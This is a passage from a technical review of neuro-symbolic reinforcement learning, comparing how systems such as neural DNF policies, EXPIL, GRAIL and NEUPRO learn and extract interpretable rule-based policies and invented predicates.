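Each G is a random number from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. Zimmer and colleagues add it to smooth the training objective, so that the system doesn't settle too early on a poor solution. The noise also makes blends unreliable. At a temperature τ of 1, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 correspond to parameters only 0.41 apart, and noise of scale 1 reverses their order in 40% of draws. A policy that depends on the order will often fail during training. If the parameters are 5 apart, the noise reverses their order in fewer than 1% of draws.

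The second change is to lower the temperature τ gradually, which exaggerates the differences between parameters. In the supervised tasks, τ falls from 1 to about 0.5. That alone would only turn weights of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.69 and 0.31, so the parameters must also move apart. The third change is dropout, which Zimmer and colleagues use to make the weights less dependent on each other. The noise and dropout fade as training goes on. After training, the system replaces every softmax with its largest entry and every fuzzy connective with the ordinary one.

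To see which parts of the system matter, they trained variants of it on their supervised family-tree and graph tasks, with five random seeds per task. They counted a seed as successful if the extracted crisp rules answered every test case correctly.

| Training method | Successful seeds |
|---|---|
| Plain softmax, no noise | 58% |
| Noise and dropout that do not fade | 68% |
| No dropout | 70% |
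| Gaussian noise in place of Gumbel noise | 80% |
| Full method | 95% |

The full method clearly helps, although more than half of the seeds succeeded even with a plain softmax. The percentages don't distinguish runs that never learned the task from runs that learned it with soft weights but whose extracted rules failed. They also come from tasks with labelled answers, and training on reward proved harder.

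### Crisp policies from reward

Zimmer and colleagues used three harder reinforcement-learning tasks. In Sorting, the agent swaps elements of a list; in Path, it follows the shortest route through a graph; and in Blocksworld, it rearranges numbered blocks to match a target. The researchers trained one version of the machine that could keep soft weights and another that had to become crisp. A third version, described below, stacks several crisp machines. The table gives the success rates of the best seeds.

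| Task | Objects in test | Soft | Crisp | Crisp, stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Path | 10 | 100% | none found | 72.8% |
| Path | 50 | 100% | none found | 24.4% |
| Blocksworld | 10 | 100% | none found | none found |
| Blocksworld | 50 | 100% | none found | none found |

Zimmer and colleagues list both Path and Sorting as tasks on which they can learn a fully interpretable policy. Elsewhere they write that they did not learn one for Path, and the success rates support this. Only the stacked machines produced a crisp policy for Path, and it failed on about a quarter of the small graphs and three quarters of the large ones.

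They blame a conflict between crisp rules and curriculum learning, in which an agent moves from small problems to larger ones. The lessons grow from 3 objects to 10 on Path, and from 2 blocks to 12 on Blocksworld. The agent advances once it solves all 100 instances in a test. If its rules become crisp in an early lesson, they probably work only for small problems and are hard to change, because a candidate with almost no weight receives almost no training signal. If the weights stay soft, the agent can pass every lesson, but its final policy is hard to make crisp.

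Stacking is a way around this. After each lesson, the system makes the machine crisp, freezes it and places a new one on top, which can use all the predicates built so far. This helped on Path but not on Blocksworld, where only imitating a teacher produced a crisp policy. The Blocksworld training problems all had seven blocks, so no curriculum was needed, and the system kept a new machine only if the extracted formula improved. The resulting stack of four machines solved every test with 10 or 50 blocks.

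This crisp policy did about as well as the soft one trained on reward. Its average reward was 0.894 against 0.904 with 10 blocks, and 0.230 against 0.159 with 50. A good crisp program for Blocksworld therefore exists and the machines can represent it, but the search by reward failed to find it.

### Neural DNF policies

A different design lets researchers see more closely what goes wrong at extraction. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, trained policies in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which means an "or" of several "and"s. The network has a layer of "and" nodes followed by a layer of "or" nodes, one for each action. It needs no rule templates. Truth values run from −1 for false to 1 for true, and each node computes

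```
y = tanh( Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + β )     where  β = δ ( maxᵢ |wᵢ| − Σᵢ |wᵢ| )
```

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The node acts as an "and" if δ is 1 and as an "or" if δ is −1. A negative weight stands for "not". During training the size of δ grows from 0.1 to 1, because the network may learn nothing if the nodes are strictly logical from the start.

Even at full strength, an "and" node may not compute a strict "and". Baugh and colleagues give the example of a node with weights 3, 1 and 1, for which β is −2. If all three conditions are true, the sum is 3 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 3. If the second is false, the sum is 3 − 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, which still counts as true. The sum is negative only if the first condition is false or both of the others are, so the node computes "the first, and at least one of the other two". A stricter formula for β avoids this, but they found it harder to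 train.

Extraction begins with pruning, in which the program tries removing each connection in turn. It keeps a connection only if removal would change the agent's course or, for policies that choose at random, shift some action's probability by more than 0.001. Pruning is therefore designed to leave the policy's behavior almost unchanged. Thresholding then sets weights below a chosen size to 0 and the rest to −6 or 6, depending on their sign. After a second round of pruning, the program writes out the nodes as rules. If the policy has one right action per state, the program thresholds both layers. Otherwise, it leaves the "or" layer unthresholded and prints a probability for each action.

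Baugh and colleagues trace the losses to thresholding. The table compares the average return (total reward) of the trained networks and the extracted programs.

| Environment | Trained network | Extracted program |
|---|---|---|
| Three corridors, agent sees its position | −3, −4, −4 | −3, −4, −4 |
| 4-cell corridor, agent sees only walls | −9.34 | −9.61 |
| 5-cell corridor, agent sees only walls | −14.21 | −15.36 |
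| 11-cell corridor, agent sees only walls | −17.43 | −17.36 |
| Blackjack | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi | 7.42 | 7.60 |
| Door Corridor | −8 | −8 |

In Taxi, an agent drives a passenger to a hotel. Baugh and colleagues could not train this network on reward, so they had it imitate a conventional network that they had trained on reward. When both sample their actions, the extracted programs have a slightly higher average return than the network, but they are not faithful to it. When the thresholded policies always took their preferred action, they failed to finish from 3.3 of the 300 possible starting states on average. In Blackjack, the network's preferred action differed from a textbook solution in 20% of states, and the extracted program's in 28%. Average return is therefore a rather weak test of faithfulness. The agreement in scores for Jiang and Luo's block policies is weak evidence for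 the same reason, and only comparing actions state by state would show whether the printed rules match those policies.

### Rules over predicates that a network invents

The Door Corridor experiment most directly concerns invented predicates. The agent sees a 3 × 3 patch of a grid and has to turn, open three doors and walk to the end. A small neural network, the encoder, turns the patch into 16 invented predicates, and the rules use only these. One rule in a program that Baugh and colleagues printed makes the agent operate a door when the invented predicate a_3 is true.

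Of 32 training runs, 26 solved the task, and 25 of those yielded a working program. In the other successful run, thresholding made two actions true at once. The "or" node for operating a door had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33 on three "and" nodes. In one state, only the "and" node with weight 0.76 was true. With the original weights, the "or" node's sum is about −1.3, so the action is false. Thresholding changes all three weights to 6, so any one true "and" node is enough to make the action true in the printed rule.

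The 25 successful programs used only true-or-false versions of the invented predicates and still finished in the fewest possible steps. Baugh and colleagues edited one of these programs by hand for two variants of the task, in which the agent has to operate the goal square as well as reach it. The edited rules worked immediately, while a conventional network trained on the original task failed without retraining. Such edits can succeed only if the program is close to the agent's actual behaviour. But the editors didn't need names for the predicates, because they could look up which ones were true at each step.

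Baugh and colleagues used answer set programming to look for definitions of predicates such as a_3. In this form of logic programming, a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy given rules. Here it looks for the smallest set of raw observations that can define each predicate. They call the result "a possible set of definitions", so other definitions may fit equally well. In a later paper, *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the procedure isn't guaranteed to find any definition. The rules may therefore be crisp and faithful to the policy even when the predicates in them remain undefined.

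### Splitting a node into several rules

The later paper also repairs much of the damage from thresholding, though its experiments are all supervised. The idea is to turn an entangled node, one that no single crisp rule can describe, into several rules. The "and" node with weights 3, 1 and 1 shows how. Thresholding can offer only "all three conditions" or "the first condition", and both are wrong. The new method keeps every condition whose weight is at least half of the largest, here 1.5. It may leave out smaller ones as long as their weights add up to less than 1.5. Either of the last two conditions can go, but not both, which gives two rules:

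```
c ← a1, a2
c ← a1, a3
```

Baugh and colleagues prove that every "and" node has a set of rules that together match it exactly, provided its inputs are strictly true or false.

Baugh and colleagues tested the method on ten classification datasets and measured how much the F1 score dropped when they replaced the network with rules. The drop was smaller than with thresholding on nine of the ten datasets. It shrank from 0.316 to 0.029 on a dataset about mushrooms, and from 0.159 to 0.007 on one about the cell cycle of budding yeast. On Covertype, the only dataset for which a neural network invented the predicates, the drop grew from 0.036 to 0.043. They suggest this may be partly because faithfulness isn't guaranteed in that case, and partly because the task is difficult.

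The method's running time also grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a node, and the method doesn't work on the "or" layer, whose inputs can lie between true and false.

For numerical inputs, the paper replaces the encoder with predicates that anyone can read. Each one compares a feature x with a learned threshold t:

```
p = tanh( (x − t) / T )
```

The temperature T decreases during training, which pushes p towards −1 or 1. Whatever the system learns, p is positive exactly when x > t, so the predicate is defined by construction. It may still lack a name. "Age above 17.9" is close to "adult", but "age above 43.6" matches no common category. These predicates resemble the distance ranges in EXPIL.

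### What a soft truth value can carry

The failure in the "or" layer shows that the degree to which a condition is true or false can matter. In one example from the disentangling paper, an "or" node has weights of 3.43 and 1.28 on two "and" nodes with values of −0.52 (false) and 0.54 (true). The "or" node outputs 0.17, which is true, but if its inputs are rounded to −1 and 1, it outputs −0.70, which is false. The original output depended on the first condition being only mildly false, which a true-or-false rule can't represent.

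Researchers have studied this effect most closely in concept bottleneck models. In these supervised systems, a network first predicts named concepts, such as "black wings", and then uses only those concepts to predict a label, such as a bird's species. Leakage occurs when a concept's value carries information beyond the concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that learns two concepts, c₁ and c₂, and the label "c₁ or c₂". When training put little emphasis on predicting the concepts correctly, the model's values for c₁ resembled the label more than the concept.

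A small calculation shows how this can happen without a single error. Suppose each concept is true half of the time, independently of the other, and the model gives c₁ these values:

| True concepts | Value for c₁ | c₁ read at 0.5 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁, with or without c₂ | 0.9 | true | true |
| only c₂ | 0.4 | false | true |
| neither | 0.1 | false | false |

Anyone who reads values above 0.5 as "true" will find that the model always gets c₁ right. But the label is true whenever the value exceeds 0.25, so the model can ignore c₂ altogether. Parisini and colleagues measure such leakage with

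```
CTL = max( 0, ( I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) ) / H(y) )
```

Here I(ĉ; y) is the information the predicted value ĉ gives about the label y, I(c; y) is the information the true concept gives, and H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the label. The true c₁ removes 38% of that uncertainty and the soft value removes all of it, so the score is 0.62.

Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues compared two models on a synthetic task, with concept accuracies of 0.993 and 0.995 and label accuracies of 0.990 and 0.991. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the correct ones, which should not have lowered accuracy. The first model reached the accuracy expected from correct concepts, but the second fell short of it by 0.301 because it had been relying on something other than the concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an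 example with photographs, in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because this helps it predict the label "male".

The simplest way to prevent leakage is to round each concept's value to true or false. A "hard" model passes only these rounded values to the next stage, and by Parisini and colleagues' definition it cannot leak. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc way of imposing a bottleneck. A low leakage score does not prove that a model is faithful. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, and the one with by far the lowest score (0.0017, against 0.0523 for a standard model) predicts the label from the image and bypasses its concepts.

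*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is not always a defect. People rarely supply every concept that a task needs, and a model restricted to an incomplete set has to be inaccurate. In a bird-recognition task with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage identified 48% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73%, and its concepts were about as accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga had trained it to give the right label when someone inserted the correct concepts, and it still responded properly to such corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five most important inputs for each species matched those of the model without leakage.

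This is a good argument for keeping some leakage in a classifier, but it is less useful to someone who wants to read a policy. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such a model explains its predictions only partially. The argument also relies on concepts with known correct values, which keep the named part of the model accurate, and invented predicates have no such values. Parisini and colleagues find that leakage grows as supervision of the concepts weakens, and a policy trained on reward has no supervision for its invented predicates. The soft values of these predicates are therefore likely to carry extra information unless something in the training discourages it.

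Leakage can still be defined for such a predicate by comparing it with its own rounded version. If v is the soft value and a the agent's action, the quantity of interest is

```
I(v; a) − I(round(v); a)
```

Rounding a predicate can lose information but cannot add it. A direct test of whether the printed rule matches the trained policy is to round the predicate inside the running policy and see whether the actions change. The 25 programs from Door Corridor passed a version of this test, reaching the goal by the shortest route using only rounded predicates. A penalty for values between true and false is unlikely to explain this result, because its listed weight in that experiment was only 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

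### An exact definition without a name

Rounding removes the information between true and false, but it doesn't make what remains a familiar concept. The printed Taxi program contains an example. Its given predicates are the 500 numbered states of the game, and one of the predicates that the network built from them is

```
conj_5 ← not state(16), not state(97), not state(123),
         not state(136), not state(479)
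```

Each state number encodes the taxi's position, the passenger's location and the destination. In the standard version of the game, the taxi is at its destination with the passenger aboard in states 16, 97 and 479. A reader might conclude that conj_5 means "not ready to drop off the passenger", and the only printed rule for dropping off a passenger does require conj_5 to be false.

The list omits state 418, the drop-off state for one of the four possible destinations. It also includes two states that have nothing to do with dropping anyone off. In state 123 the passenger is still waiting to be picked up, and in state 136 the taxi is carrying the passenger but hasn't arrived. The name is therefore wrong in three of the 500 states. A perfect extraction method would have preserved all three exceptions, because it compares the program with the network, and the two can agree in every state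 on a predicate that people have no word for.

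## Predicates computed from coordinates and images

The Taxi predicate conj_5 has no ordinary name, but a reader can list the states it covers because the designers numbered every state. Most games give an agent only positions or pixels, so a system needs rules for how near counts as "close" and what counts as "left of". Several systems learn part of these rules during training. They differ mainly in how much of the predicates' meaning people or language models supply beforehand.

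### Ranges drawn from a teacher's play

EXPIL, the system by Sha and colleagues, starts with recordings of a trained teacher agent. For each action in a game, the researchers drew 800 recorded states in which the teacher took that action. Each state lists which objects are present and where they are. Besides its formulas for distance and direction, the system is given one predicate, NotExist, which is true when an object is missing.

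In Getout, the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. The system divides distance into 100 ranges and direction into 90, so that a range covers 1% of the maximum distance or 4 degrees. Applied to the agent and the other three objects, this produces more than 800 candidate predicates. Two scores determine which of them are useful. For an action a, let S⁺ be the recorded states in which the teacher took a, S⁻ the states in which it did something else, and r(s) the candidate's truth value in state s. Then

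```
necessity   = (1 / |S⁺|) · Σ r(s)          over s in S⁺
sufficiency = (1 / |S⁻|) · Σ (1 − r(s))    over s in S⁻
```

Necessity is how often the predicate is true when the teacher takes the action. Sufficiency is how often it is false when the teacher does something else. A predicate that is always true has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

Necessity and sufficiency are looser here than in logic. Suppose a predicate is true in 200 of the 800 recorded jumps and in 80 of the 1,600 other states. Its necessity is 0.25 and its sufficiency 0.95, and 71% of the recorded states in which it is true are jumps. But that 71% depends on the sample having the same number of states for each action. If the teacher jumps in only 5% of the steps in a real game, it will jump in about 21% of the states where the predicate is true, despite the predicate's high sufficiency.

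Predicates that test for a narrow range are rarely true. In Getout, only 15% to 25% of the candidates have a necessity above 0.01, depending on the action. Fewer than 2% exceed 0.1, the level at which Sha and colleagues call a candidate promising. The system combines the promising candidates into rules by adding one condition at a time and keeping the best results.

The system then invents broader predicates by joining rules that differ only in their range. A hundred ranges could combine in about 10³⁰ ways, so it doesn't try them all. It starts with the union of all the ranges, which has high necessity and low sufficiency, and repeatedly removes the range whose removal raises sufficiency most, until sufficiency reaches a threshold. The procedure doesn't require the remaining ranges to be adjacent.

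### A "safe jumping distance"

The one joined predicate that Sha and colleagues print, from Getout, did end up with adjacent ranges:

```
InvP1 ← Dist[0.04,0.05)(enemy, player)
InvP1 ← Dist[0.05,0.06)(enemy, player)
InvP1 ← Dist[0.06,0.07)(enemy, player)
InvP1 ← Dist[0.07,0.08)(enemy, player)
```

InvP1 is true when the enemy is between 4% and 8% of the maximum distance away. All four printed rules for jumping use it, together with conditions such as "the key is gone" or "the enemy lies in a direction between 4 and 8 degrees". Sha and colleagues interpret it as a safe jumping distance.

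The definition is exact and also applies in states that nobody recorded. "Enemy between 4% and 8% away" means the same thing in every state, so it can serve as the predicate's name, though not a memorable one. "Safe jumping distance" is different because it is a claim about what happens after a jump. Both scores depend only on when the teacher jumped, not on the reward or whether the agent survived. If the teacher had habitually jumped too early, the same procedure would have produced a range further out, and an observer might still have named it "safe jumping distance".

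InvP1 is false when the enemy is closer than 4%. This may be because a jump from there fails, or because the teacher had always jumped by then, so the recordings contain few such states. The scores don't show which explanation is correct, and the advice about what to do when the enemy is very close depends on the answer.

EXPIL uses reward only after it has finished inventing predicates, when it learns a weight for each rule by playing. InvP1 therefore summarises a teacher's behaviour, and the argument that equal actions earn equal reward applies to it only indirectly, through the teacher's training.

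The table gives the size of each policy and its average score. "Single" predicates have one range and "joined" predicates have several.

| Game | Single | Joined | Rules | EXPIL | Neural agent | Human | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getout | 10 | 1 | 27 | 13.7 | 3.8 | 13.5 | −22.5 |
| Loot | 32 | 6 | 101 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| Threefish | 20 | 5 | 59 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 2.5 | −0.7 |

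In Loot the agent matches keys to locks, and in Threefish it eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones. Sha and colleagues conclude that EXPIL outperforms neural agents in all three games, but in Loot the neural agent scored slightly higher. Without the task-specific predicates it normally relies on, NUDGE, an earlier rule-based agent, scored below random play in Getout and Loot and barely above it in Threefish, so the invented predicates clearly contributed to EXPIL's scores.

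The policies for Loot and Threefish don't use distance, and they divide direction into only 8 and 10 ranges respectively. Loot's 45-degree ranges are close to the points of a compass, so each predicate is easier to picture than a 4-degree slice. The policies are still hard to read because they have many rules. When several rules apply at once, the agent uses learned weights to choose between them, and Sha and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no logical explanation for that choice.

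### Learning "left of" from reward and a language model

EXPIL only chooses ranges for fixed formulas, so its predicates are definite. GRAIL, by Shindo and colleagues, leaves much more to training. Each of its spatial predicates is a small neural network with 2,305 adjustable numbers and two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units. The inputs are the player's horizontal and vertical offsets from another object, divided by the screen's width and height.

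The freedom is useful because predicates with the same name need different boundaries in different games. In Kangaroo, the Atari game where the player climbs ladders to rescue its joey, "left of the ladder" is useful only if the ladder is on the player's platform. In Seaquest, by contrast, a submarine can approach a diver from any height. In Skiing, the player has to steer before reaching a flag.

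People or language models supply everything else. The names and rules exist before training, and for Kangaroo the rules for movement are

```
right_ladder ← left_of_ladder(player, Ladder)
left_ladder  ← right_of_ladder(player, Ladder)
up_ladder    ← on_ladder(player, Ladder)
```

A language model also writes a short program for each spatial predicate, which Shindo and colleagues call a proxy function. It returns a truth value for any offset and represents the ordinary meaning of the name. During training, the system compares the learned function v with the proxy g on a grid of 49 × 49 offsets. The alignment loss is the average over all predicates and grid points of

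```
− [ g · log v + (1 − g) · log(1 − v) ]
```

If g is 1 at some point and v is 0.9, that point contributes 0.11. If v is 0.1, it contributes 2.30. The complete training objective, which the system minimises, is

```
L = L_RL + (1 − γ · t/T) · c · L_CA
```

L_RL is the usual loss for learning from reward, L_CA is the alignment loss, t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. The coefficient c sets the strength of the alignment loss, and γ sets how fast it fades. With c = 0.3 and γ = 1, the alignment loss has a weight of 0.3 at the start, 0.15 halfway through and 0 at the end. The grid covers all possible offsets, including those that never occur in the game, where the alignment loss is the only direct signal about what the predicate means.

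### Breaking a circular dependency

Learning the rules and the predicates together is circular. The agent cannot tell which rules are useful until their predicates mean something, but the predicates receive a training signal only through the rules. This problem was less severe for Jiang and Luo's agent because its definitions were ultimately built from given predicates.

GRAIL avoids this circularity by training in two stages. In the first, which lasts 10 million steps, the researchers fix the rule weights, remove all enemies, switch off the neural part of the agent and reward only major achievements, such as reaching the joey or rescuing six divers. In the thesis behind GRAIL, *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Rößler (2025) explains that fixing the weights prevents a preference for certain rules from obscuring what the predicates have learned.

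In the second stage, which lasts 60 million steps, the enemies return. The movement predicates stay frozen while a neural policy learns to handle fast reactions. A blending module, with its own rules and predicates such as close_by_enemy, sets how much each policy controls the next action. Rößler gives another reason for the separation: when both policies can choose the same actions, the reward alone isn't enough to determine which policy earned it. The blending module might also stop using the rule-based policy, since the neural policy can collect frequent small rewards more easily.

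### What alignment added

Shindo and colleagues compared several sources for the predicates in the simplified games and trained each learned version three times. The table shows average returns.

| Source of the predicates | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Written by GPT-4o, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Written by Claude, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
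| Learned from reward, aligned to GPT-4o's proxies | 3,540 | 874 |
| Learned from reward, aligned to Claude's proxies | 3,625 | 981 |
| None (purely neural agent) | 1,045 | 453 |

In Kangaroo, neither the language model's definitions nor reward was enough alone, but combining them nearly matched the experts' predicates. In Seaquest, predicates learned from reward alone did about as well as the experts' and better than those aligned to GPT-4o's proxies. In Skiing, where returns are negative, GPT-4o's unchanged definitions scored −5,171, better than the −5,253 of the version that learned from them. The best language-model version, aligned to Claude's proxies, scored −5,021.

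The Kangaroo result supports Shindo and colleagues' warning that reward alone often yields poor predicates. It gives weaker support to the theoretical argument that reward cannot distinguish good predicates from odd ones, because the agent without alignment earned about a third as much reward as the aligned one. The better predicates did earn more reward in that game, but training without alignment failed to find them.

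Rößler's analysis suggests why. Kangaroo has several ladders, and the rule for going right applies if the player is left of any of them. When going right earns a reward, the system has to raise the truth value of left_of_ladder for some ladder, but the reward doesn't indicate which. The system combines the ladders' truth values using a smooth approximation of the maximum. With Rößler's smoothing parameter of 0.01, a ladder with value v receives a share of the training signal proportional to exp(v/0.01). If one ladder has a value of 0.50 and another 0.45, the first receives e⁵, or about 148, times as much signal. A small chance difference early in training can therefore determine which ladder gets the credit.

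In a fixed level, training can also settle on a predicate that responds to the wrong ladder. Because the ladders do not move, the player's offset from a ladder on another platform always equals its offset from the nearby ladder plus a constant. A function that is high at these shifted offsets can recommend going right in the same places as the correct function. If it also causes no wrong moves when the system applies it to the remaining ladders, the reward gives no signal to correct it.

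### What the heat maps reveal

Each function has only two inputs, so you can draw it as a heat map over the game screen. For Kangaroo, the proxies capture the general idea of left and right but fit the platforms badly. GPT-4o's version covers almost the full width of each platform, but the band is too thin. Claude's covers nearly the full height but stops too close to the ladder. The learned versions form horizontal bands that follow the platforms. Shindo and colleagues show the best run and report similar patterns in the others.

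A more accurate name for this predicate would be "left of the ladder, on the same platform". The earlier system *BlendRL* (2024) wrote these as two conditions:

```
right_ladder ← left_of(player, Ladder), same_floor(player, Ladder)
```

GRAIL's rule has only one predicate for the two relations, so its network had to learn both under a name that mentions one of them. The learned predicate can still be described naturally, but someone relying on its printed name would expect it to be true on other platforms too.

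In Skiing, the network aligned to Claude's proxies made left_of_flag true mainly above the flag and to its left, which fits the need to steer early. In the blending module for Seaquest, the region where close_by_enemy is true became wide and flat. Enemies swim in from the sides, so one at the player's height is a threat from further away than one above or below. "About to reach the player" might describe the predicate better than "close by".

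Other heat maps contain plain errors. Some versions of left_of_ladder are true beside an unrelated ladder on another platform, as Rößler's explanation predicts. Some versions of on_ladder respond to the top platform even when evaluated for a lower ladder, which Shindo and colleagues attribute to the large reward for reaching the top. That predicate seems to partly encode where going up leads to reward, which makes it a reward-fitting construct despite its familiar name. According to Shindo and colleagues, such errors typically occur when the alignment coefficient is too low.

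A higher coefficient is not always better. A comparison in Kangaroo tested c at 0.3 and 1.0, with alignment that stayed constant or faded to zero. The agents reached more goals as their predicates moved away from the proxies, and fading alignment made learning faster and less sensitive to c. The proxy evidently works best as a starting point. The alignment loss doesn't measure how recognisable a predicate is, because it rises both when the network correctly learns about platforms and when it picks the wrong ladder. Shindo and colleagues chose among four values of c by the agent's performance, which doesn't reliably separate these cases either.

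Performance in the full games is an even less certain guide. In Kangaroo, the agent aligned to Claude's proxies had the highest return, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per episode, while the agent with expert predicates reached it 3.48 times. In Seaquest, the expert version had the highest return, 4,706, but completed no rescues, while the version aligned to GPT-4o's proxies averaged 1.05. Shooting enemies earns many points, and the neural policy can do that regardless of what the "left of" predicate means.

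### Could left and right trade places?

Shindo and colleagues' warning that "left" and "right" could trade meanings is too strong for the first stage of their training, in which the rules are fixed and the action "right" always moves the player to the right. If the two predicates traded meanings, a player standing to the left of a ladder would keep moving left, away from it, and would never climb it or get the reward for reaching the top.

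The Seaquest result supports the same conclusion. Without alignment, the agent's return was within 3% of the experts'. An agent that swam away from every diver could hardly have achieved that, so its predicates must have kept roughly the right orientation.

A swap leaves the agent's reward unchanged only under particular conditions. One is that the rules change to match, as they can with interchangeable invented predicates, but GRAIL's program contains no "go right if right_of" rule to which training could move the weight. Another is that the rules use both predicates in the same way. For example, an agent that shoots whether the enemy is on its left or its right behaves identically after a swap. A swap also makes no difference while the agent has never reached a reward, because both orientations earn nothing and training favours neither. A randomly initialised network may then remain stuck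 with the wrong orientation, which would be a failure of exploration rather than a symmetry in the task.

Even when reward fixes a predicate's orientation, it does so according to the predicate's role in the rules, so the name is only as reliable as the rule's author. If a language model had mistakenly written "go right if right_of_ladder", reward would push right_of_ladder towards being true when the player is to the left of the ladder.

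An anonymous reviewer for the Neurosymbolic AI Journal similarly argues that the rules, names and proxies already establish which concept each GRAIL predicate represents, and that interaction with the game only adjusts the concept's boundaries. The reviewer therefore objects to the claim that GRAIL grounds concepts autonomously. The comparison without alignment doesn't settle whether it does, because it removes the alignment loss but keeps the rules.

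The reviewer proposed an informative experiment: assigning the proxies to the wrong predicates at random. Swapping the proxies for left and right while keeping the rules the same would make the alignment loss and the reward pull each predicate in opposite directions. If a predicate then recovered its correct orientation as the alignment loss faded, the recovery would be due to the rules and the game.

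### Reading block positions from pixels

The block-stacking agent by Payani and Fekri contains one learned predicate that training does tie down and another that it doesn't. Its only input is an image of 64 × 64 pixels. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, reads two predicates from it: posH(X,Y), which gives the column Y of box X, and posV(X,Y), which gives its height. Rules written by the designers turn these into familiar relations:

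```
sameH(X,Y) ← posH(X,Z), posH(Y,Z)
on(X,Y)    ← sameH(X,Y), posV(X,Z), posV(Y,T), inc(T,Z)
```

`inc(T,Z)` means Z is one more than T. Other rules define `above` and `isCovered`. A penalty during training encourages the network to place the floor at height 0.

These definitions leave little freedom in posV. If the network reversed the heights of the boxes, the bottom box of a column would seem to lie on the one above it. isCovered would then mark the top box as covered, and the agent would keep trying to lift the wrong one. The designers' relations use posH only to check whether two boxes are in the same column, so with four boxes and five columns, the network can number the columns in any of 5! = 120 orders without affecting these relations. Unless the rule for move refers to column numbers directly, all of these orders yield the same reward.

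Payani and Fekri added further constraints when they wanted readable results, to make the learned positions follow their intended grid. They note that such constraints don't necessarily speed up learning.

The rule for move that they print uses these concepts:

```
move(X,Y)  ← moveable(X,Y), not lower(X,Y)
move(X,Y)  ← moveable(X,Y), isBlue(Y)
lower(X,Y) ← posV(X,Z), posV(Y,T), lessthan(Z,T)
```

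The task is to build a single column on the blue box. moveable(X,Y), another of the designers' definitions, requires both boxes to be free and the move to change something. Each condition is easy to understand, but the printed rule cannot finish a column of three or more boxes. The last move always lifts a box from the floor to the top of the column. That box is lower than its destination, so the first clause forbids the move, and the second doesn't apply because the blue box is at the bottom. Without the "not", the rules first put a box on the blue one and then add each loose box to the column without a wasted move, so the negation is probably a misprint. A reader can find the problem only because the designers fixed what posV and its numbers mean.

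With five boxes, this agent learned the task in about 20,000 episodes, while a conventional neural agent needed more than 130,000 and remained unreliable. The designers' definitions thus helped learning as well as readability. Such definitions were not enough for Asterix, an Atari game in which the player collects objects and dodges predators. The network had to recognise four kinds of object, some of them overlapping, on an 8 × 12 grid. Payani and Fekri added 20 or 50 labelled scenes, and with 50 the agent eventually scored between 30,000 and 40,000. They also wrote the predicates for dangerous moves themselves.

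### Safety rules that supervise their own predicates

Fixed rules can supply even more of a predicate's meaning when people label the rules' conclusions. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, NEUPRO, which is supervised and uses no reward. Experts write rules such as "a scene is unsafe if the robot holds a sharp object close to a person", and people label whether each photograph satisfies the rules that apply to it. An object detector finds objects such as the robot, the person and scissors. A small network then estimates predicates such as "holding" and "close", and differentiable logic combines them into a verdict. The error in the verdict trains the network.

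The labels needn't specify whether the scissors are close to the person. If a scene is unsafe under this rule, all the rule's conditions must hold, so training raises all their values. If the scene is safe, at least one condition must be false, but the label doesn't show which. Reasoning shortcuts are still possible. If the robot held something in every training photograph, for instance, "holding" could come to mean almost anything those photographs have in common. Using the same predicate in several rules or tasks makes such shortcuts harder to learn.

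Ye and colleagues tested eight learned predicates on five images each and found them more accurate than two vision-language models. NEUPRO classified safety correctly in 92% to 100% of scenes on the seven individual tasks and in 92% on all tasks combined, where the better vision-language model reached 55%. The predicates also remained accurate for new objects and in other tasks that needed the same concept, which is better evidence of what they mean than accuracy on familiar scenes. However, five images per predicate is a small test, and the system depends on the object detector and on experts having written every relevant rule.

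*Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) goes further and trains its predicate network on the correct truth values, which software derives from object positions in Atari games. The network only has to learn to recognise predicates that are already defined. At the other extreme, the supervised system in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) learns placeholder predicates from images, and a language model interprets them afterwards.

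### How much meaning came from outside

The systems that produced recognisable predicates divided the work very differently between people and training:

| System | Supplied in advance | Left to training | Training signal for the predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPIL | Formulas for distance and direction | Which ranges to keep and join | A teacher's actions |
| GRAIL | Names, rules and a language model's definitions | The boundaries of each relation | Reward and alignment loss |
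| dNL-ILP, stacking | Higher-level definitions and constraints on the grid | Reading positions from images | Reward and penalties |
| dNL-ILP, Asterix | Definitions of dangerous moves | Recognising objects | Reward and 20 or 50 labelled scenes |
| NEUPRO | Safety rules and an object detector | Recognising properties and relations | Human safety labels |

EXPIL needed the least information about any particular game, but its predicates, like learned thresholds, were almost certain to be readable. It is still uncertain whether the ranges correspond to anything a person would want to name.

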